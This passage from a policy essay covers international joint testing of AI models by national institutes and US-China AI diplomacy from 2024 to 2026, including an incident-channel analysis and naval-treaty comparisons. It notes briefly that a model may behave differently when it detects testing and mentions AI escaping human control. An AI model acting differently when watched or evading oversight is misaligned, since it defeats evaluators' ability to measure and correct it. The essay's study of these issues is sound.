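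On a reading test, Britain's testers scored the model at 73.3, Singapore's at 77.5 and America's at 82.7, and they could not remove the gap by fixing code. The Americans had written detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it only basic instructions. All three scores were correct, but they measured slightly different things. For a dangerous capability, the highest score is usually the most relevant, because someone who wants to misuse a model will also work hard on the instructions.

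The 2025 exercises also depended on judgement. For the February exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. The testers also used a third AI model as a judge, and its verdicts differed from the human reviewers' most often in Japanese, in 18.9% of cases.

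Some disagreements came from differences in national law. Canadian reviewers reviewed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, and the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems expired there in 2016. A request to copy "The Waste Land" therefore no longer tested whether a model would help someone break the law. An institute in a country with longer copyright could fairly mark the same answer as a failure.

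In July 2025 the members tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, found that the two agents had average pass rates of about 46% and 23% in the tests on fraud and leaks. AI judges disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the judge and the language. The reviewers were also unsure about some questions, such as whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

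Britain, the EU and Australia ran the hacking tests. The choice of test affected the success rate more than any setting they changed, and some failures were the testers' fault. One task misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

The members mostly divided the work in these two exercises. Singapore ran the main language tests, for example, and the other institutes reviewed answers in languages their staff knew. This was efficient but gave them few chances to check whether separate institutes would reach the same result.

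### Two institutes, the same three agents

Singapore and South Korea later tried a more direct comparison outside the Network's three exercises. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and customer service scenarios, six written by each country's institute. In one, an agent had to summarise a meeting for staff and outside guests without telling the guests that the company might sue their employer. Both institutes tested the same three models ten times on each scenario, with the same scoring rules and the same AI judge, but each built its own software and test environment.

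The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did the whole task correctly and handled all the data safely:

| Scenarios written by | Model | Singapore's result | Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two figures are within five points of each other, although Baek and colleagues stress how hard it was to reproduce results. Each figure comes from 52 to 60 runs, so differences of that size could easily be chance. In the sixth pair, Model B on Singapore's scenarios, the institutes were 23 points apart. They agreed that the model handled data safely in nearly every run, but differed over how often it completed the task correctly.

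Both institutes also found Model B the safest of the three on both sets of scenarios. They disagreed about accuracy on the Korean set, where Singapore's institute rated Model B highest and Korea's rated Model A highest.

This is encouraging for comparing models but less so for enforcing a limit. If a rule allowed only agents that did everything right in at least half their runs, Model B would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea on Singapore's scenarios. This would happen even though the two institutes are friendly and had agreed on the scoring in advance. R Street's claim that AI has no equivalent of tonnage is too strong for rankings, but it holds for a threshold of this kind.

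### Did the new name mark a retreat from safety?

The language around the Network has changed. At the founding meeting, Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, warned against advancing AI as fast as possible "without thinking of the consequences", TIME reported. By February 2026 the American aim was to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The British announcement of the Network's new name mentions safety only when it gives the old name, and presents testing mainly as a way to build trust so that people will use AI. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes.

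On the more favourable reading, a narrower purpose kept the United States in the Network. The Americans had missed both joint exercises of 2025, although the hacking tests used software their institute had written. They then hosted the San Diego meeting, and the Network based its first guide partly on an American draft. The timing fits this reading, but neither the American nor the British government said the purpose was narrowed for this reason. The British spoke of long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

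The work has changed less than the name. In 2024, institutes with "safety" in their titles tested a model on school mathematics problems, while in 2026, after the name change, Singapore and Korea tested whether agents leak private information. The favourable reading therefore seems more accurate for the testing itself. However, the members did lose a reason to ask which results should worry governments, because a body devoted to measurement can leave that question to others, unlike one whose stated purpose is to understand risks.

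### What the first guide covers

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the Network's paper on tests that a computer can mark, advises testers to record the exact model version and settings, check AI judges against human ones, and keep the questions used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final score. To address the problem behind the reading scores of 2024, it says that testers should always mark answers in the same way but may give different models different instructions if they want to find out the most each model can do.

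The guide does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether it helps people do things they could not do before, or how to interpret the results. These omissions matter because assessing the Seoul ministers' two dangers, help with weapons and escape from human control, depends heavily on such evidence. The guide also mostly leaves out agents, which the Network plans to work on next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

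The Network also warns that a model may behave differently when its input suggests that someone is testing it. Naval inspectors would not have had this difficulty, because a battleship weighed the same whether or not anyone was measuring it, even if its government lied about the weight.

### A method without a limit

A shared method is useful even when governments have not agreed on any limit. One institute can check another's result instead of starting again, and a small country can use tests it could not afford to develop. Common tests could also add to the International AI Safety Report by showing whether a new model has worsened one of the dangers the report describes.

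Agreement on method is also easier while little depends on the scores. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) explains that the aim was to improve testing, not to rank models, and in both exercises of 2025 the testers did not disclose which model earned which score. In 1929, changing one factor in the yardstick could have meant several fewer ships for a navy. If governments banned models above a certain score, companies and ministers would fight over instructions like those that made the difference between 73 and 83 on the reading test.

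Technical partners can also overestimate how much they agree. At the League's disarmament commission in 1926, Jones and Britain's Vice-Admiral Aubrey Smith argued together for limiting navies by type of ship, while the French wanted a single total for each country. Braisted thinks this cooperation may have led the Americans, British and Japanese to underestimate their own differences. Their talks at Geneva broke down a year later.

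The Network has left a comparable question open. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) reports that members agree every test needs a clear objective, but have not settled whether testers should begin with a theory of how a capability would lead to harm. Two institutes could therefore follow the same procedure, get the same score and still give their governments opposite advice.

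China's absence limits the Network more than any gap in its methods does. The members are mostly partners who already share a good deal with each other, so their agreement is weak evidence of what rivals would accept. The American aim of countering authoritarian influence also makes it harder for China to treat the Network's methods as neutral. But the guide and much of the testing software are public, so Chinese testers could use them without joining.

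Better evidence of a common measure would come from institutes in two rival states testing the same version of one model. They would agree beforehand on the scoring and on what result would count as dangerous, and each would commit to its verdict before seeing the other's. The evidence would be most convincing if the model came from one of the two countries and the verdict was one that country's government did not want. American and Chinese testers could try this now with a downloadable model, without asking any company for access. For a closed model, they would probably need the developer's help, and perhaps permission from a government that regards the other side's testers as spies.

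## Do talks between the United States and China do what the summits cannot?

American and Chinese testers could run a joint test like that only if their governments allowed it. The two governments have held talks on AI outside the summits since 2024. Institutionalists look for shared expectations mostly in meetings where many states make promises in front of one another, while realists expect the strongest powers to settle important matters between themselves.

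The three largest naval powers negotiated at the same conferences until January 1936, but Britain and the United States settled most of their dispute over cruisers privately before the London conference of 1930. At the AI summits, the United States and China are two delegations among a hundred or so, and the summit texts leave out weapons. If the two governments want to discuss military AI, they have to do so elsewhere.

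### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American team came from the White House and the State Department, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese team.

The two governments issued no joint text and described the meeting differently. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance.

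The next step, which was narrower and more successful, came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in nearly the same words. The promise was probably easy to make, since neither government was known to be planning to give a machine that decision, and neither could check what the other did. But the United States, Britain and France had already made the promise and China had not, so American planners did learn something from China's commitment. No AI summit has produced anything similar.

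### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and AI came up again when he met Xi in South Korea that October. Xi listed it among the areas where the two countries could cooperate, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, according to Fortune (2025).

Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The first agreement listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) was to build a relationship of "strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the meeting with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. In July the Chinese foreign ministry referred to an "important consensus" between the two presidents on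 AI, but its remarks in Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) gave no details.

The two governments were quarrelling throughout this period. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese satellite firms and oil refineries around the time of the visit. It also describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

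Talks between officials resumed on 20 September in New York, this time with trade negotiators in charge. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the American one, and their main subject was trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators have more authority than the officials who met in 2024 and can offer something in return for a concession, but a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the talks on AI.

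Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The governments agreed to set up regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They published separate texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "in November 2026".

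Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence," a term researchers normally use for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the new name, but China kept the old one in its own text the next day. The date matters more than the name, since an American official could read "by November" as a deadline that a meeting in October would satisfy.

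### What an incident channel could do

Some people compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. That begins to define an incident, but the two governments could easily disagree about what threatens national security.

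A made-up case shows why the definition matters. An AI agent from one country breaks into the computers of a power company in the other. The victim's government initially thinks there is a 40% chance that this was a deliberate attack and a 60% chance that it was an accident. If it was an attack, the attacker would call half the time anyway and pretend it was an accident. Suppose the two sides have a clear rule, so that a government reports 90% of real accidents. After a call, the victim should put the chance of an attack at

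(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.20 / 0.74 ≈ 27%

Without a clear rule, officials might report only 55% of accidents, because they are unsure whether an event counts or fear embarrassment.

| Reporting rule | Accidents reported | Chance of an attack, after a call | Chance of an attack, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 27% | 77% |
| Vague | 55% | 38% | 43% |

Under the vague rule, the victim learns almost nothing from either a call or silence. The clear rule makes a call reassuring but silence alarming. That would be dangerous if the other government was silent only because the company responsible had not yet told it about the accident. A useful channel therefore depends on companies reporting quickly to their own governments, and American and Chinese officials would each have to arrange that at home.

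The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. AI incidents and military crises could overlap, for instance if an AI agent got into a military network, so the officials running the two channels would need to know about each other's calls.

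### The round due in November

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due by November took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, does not mention a separate round. The two governments could have held one without announcing it.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first session by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. This resembles the institutionalist argument, but trust built through farm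 trade may not carry over to software that each side suspects the other of using to attack it.

### Chips and global rules in the week of Shenzhen

On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes these steps. Dodge and Hochberg had recommended blocking this kind of cloud access as an alternative to arms control.

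Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could still buy, with a licence, was the H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's range. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If they switch to their own, the United States will learn less from its sales records about how much computing power China has, and may find it harder to use chips as a rough measure in a later agreement, the way the naval powers used tons.

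The restrictions broke no promise made in Washington or Shenzhen, since the two governments had agreed to talk about AI risks, not to sell each other chips. But they show that the American government was unwilling to give up an advantage for the sake of the talks. By contrast, MacDonald and Hoover each held back warships in the summer of 1929 while still negotiating.

The two presidents also disagreed in public about wider rules. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported his warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The same day, Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control.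 These positions are compatible, because two countries can coordinate without a global regulator, but Xi was asking for more than Trump had offered in public.

### What did the presidents agree about military decisions?

The most interesting result of Shenzhen came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

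These statements differ in scope. Some ships and bases have defences that can fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a person would react too slowly. The first version might require a human decision for every shot, while the other two might require none, because one shot is not a major operation. The last version covers only the launch of an operation, so an AI system might be free to choose targets after that.

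"Involvement" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by a machine is involved in the decision, but has little chance to change it. In Lima the two governments had written "human control", but only about a single decision.

There is no public sign that the Shenzhen understanding is in writing. Bessent described it orally, and Reuters mentioned no document. China's official account of the meeting does not confirm it either. In that account, Xi's remark about human control is about AI in general and does not mention military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but a Chinese general who read only his own government's account would not know about the new rule. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained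 how the understanding would work.

The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers more than the Lima statement, since it extends from nuclear weapons to other military action. But it is weaker evidence of what the two governments expect from each other. The planned memorandum between the two armed forces would be a natural place to write it down and define "major operation".

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
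|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions; wanted the UN to lead |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity" | A "consensus" on AI, in the foreign ministry's words in July |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue, next exchange "by" November; incident channel | "AI" dialogue, next exchange "in" November; incident channel |
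| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions, in Bessent's words | Human control of AI in general, in Xi's words |

### Could these talks prepare a wider agreement?

The hopeful comparison is with the private naval talks of 1929, in which MacDonald and the Americans needed only four months to reduce their disagreement to three cruisers. The two presidents are due to meet again about six months before the AI summit opens in Geneva on 21 June 2027, which would leave time for something similar. The subjects also overlap, since Xi's call for human control is close to the Seoul ministers' concern about AI that escapes human oversight, the second danger they named.

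Hoover and MacDonald had advantages that Trump and Xi lack. They knew exactly which question they had to settle, and both wanted to take the answer to a conference. Neither was trying to use an agreement to hold back the other's economy. The relationship between the United States and China is more like the one between the United States and Japan at the time, when naval planners in each country treated the other as a likely enemy.

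The American government has also said it does not want the talks to lead to wider rules. Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. China wants a wider agreement, but mainly through the UN. When a journalist asked whether the dialogue with the United States would be enough for global governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China would also keep talking to the Americans. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports his answer, which did not mention the AI summits.

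A shared definition of an AI incident is probably the most useful thing the two governments could bring to Geneva in 2027. It would not limit companies or create a regulator, so Kratsios's objection might not apply to it. Even R Street, which opposes enforceable limits, supports crisis channels. The United States and China would first have to agree on the definition, and they have not yet publicly agreed on what to call AI. If they did settle on a definition, Switzerland could invite other governments to use it.

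### Do the talks bypass the summits?

A less hopeful view is that the two powers are moving the important questions out of wider meetings. The best evidence comes from the G20, which the United States chairs in 2026. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, July 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had hollowed out the group's agenda and saw the Miami summit as a backdrop for a meeting between the two presidents. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) lists "super intelligence" among the themes, but under the heading of innovation.

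This view does not fit the order of events at the AI summits. The Paris statement of February 2025 left out severe risk fifteen months before the Beijing summit and nineteen months before the new dialogue. Governments dropped the subject from the summits while the United States and China were barely discussing it with each other. China is also building its own organisation in Shanghai and supporting the UN dialogue, so it has not given up on wider forums.

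Talks between the two governments could still leave other countries uninformed. An AI agent that breaks out of a laboratory in California or Hangzhou can damage computers in Kenya or Brazil, and people there will not receive warnings through a channel between Washington and Beijing. During the private naval talks of 1929, France and Italy at least received regular reports. If the American and Chinese governments sent similar reports to other countries, they could keep their talks small and others informed.

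### Talks as a way of managing rivalry

So far, the evidence best supports the simpler explanation that the two governments use the talks to keep their rivalry under control. They discuss AI alongside tariffs, fentanyl and rare earths, and compete over it outside the talks. Bessent said that rivalry over AI would not affect the understanding on military decisions. He also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

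Regular contact between the two governments would still be worth having. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit research group, argues for establishing it before anything goes wrong. Officials who already know one another will waste less time in an emergency and will be better able to judge whether a reassuring message is true. The argument is institutionalist but modest, since it doesn't require the two governments to agree on how far AI development should go.

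It is harder to judge how long the contact will last. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, far more often than the AI summits convene. But China happened to host the Asia-Pacific leaders that year and the United States the G20, which gave the two presidents convenient occasions to meet. Other countries will host in 2027. "As long as you and I are in charge", Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." Other officials have little reason to plan on an agreement that depends on two men, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

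ABC News reported that Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, saw the plans for working-level and military talks as an attempt to make the stability "more durable and institutionalized". Trade is the furthest along, with a board that has met and subordinate groups that are forming. In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could give the AI dialogue its own timetable.

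The next chance for the two governments is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Tariffs will probably take up much of the meeting, because the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. A useful result on AI would be a short text, published by both governments in the same words, that sets a date for the next round of the dialogue and defines what counts as an incident.
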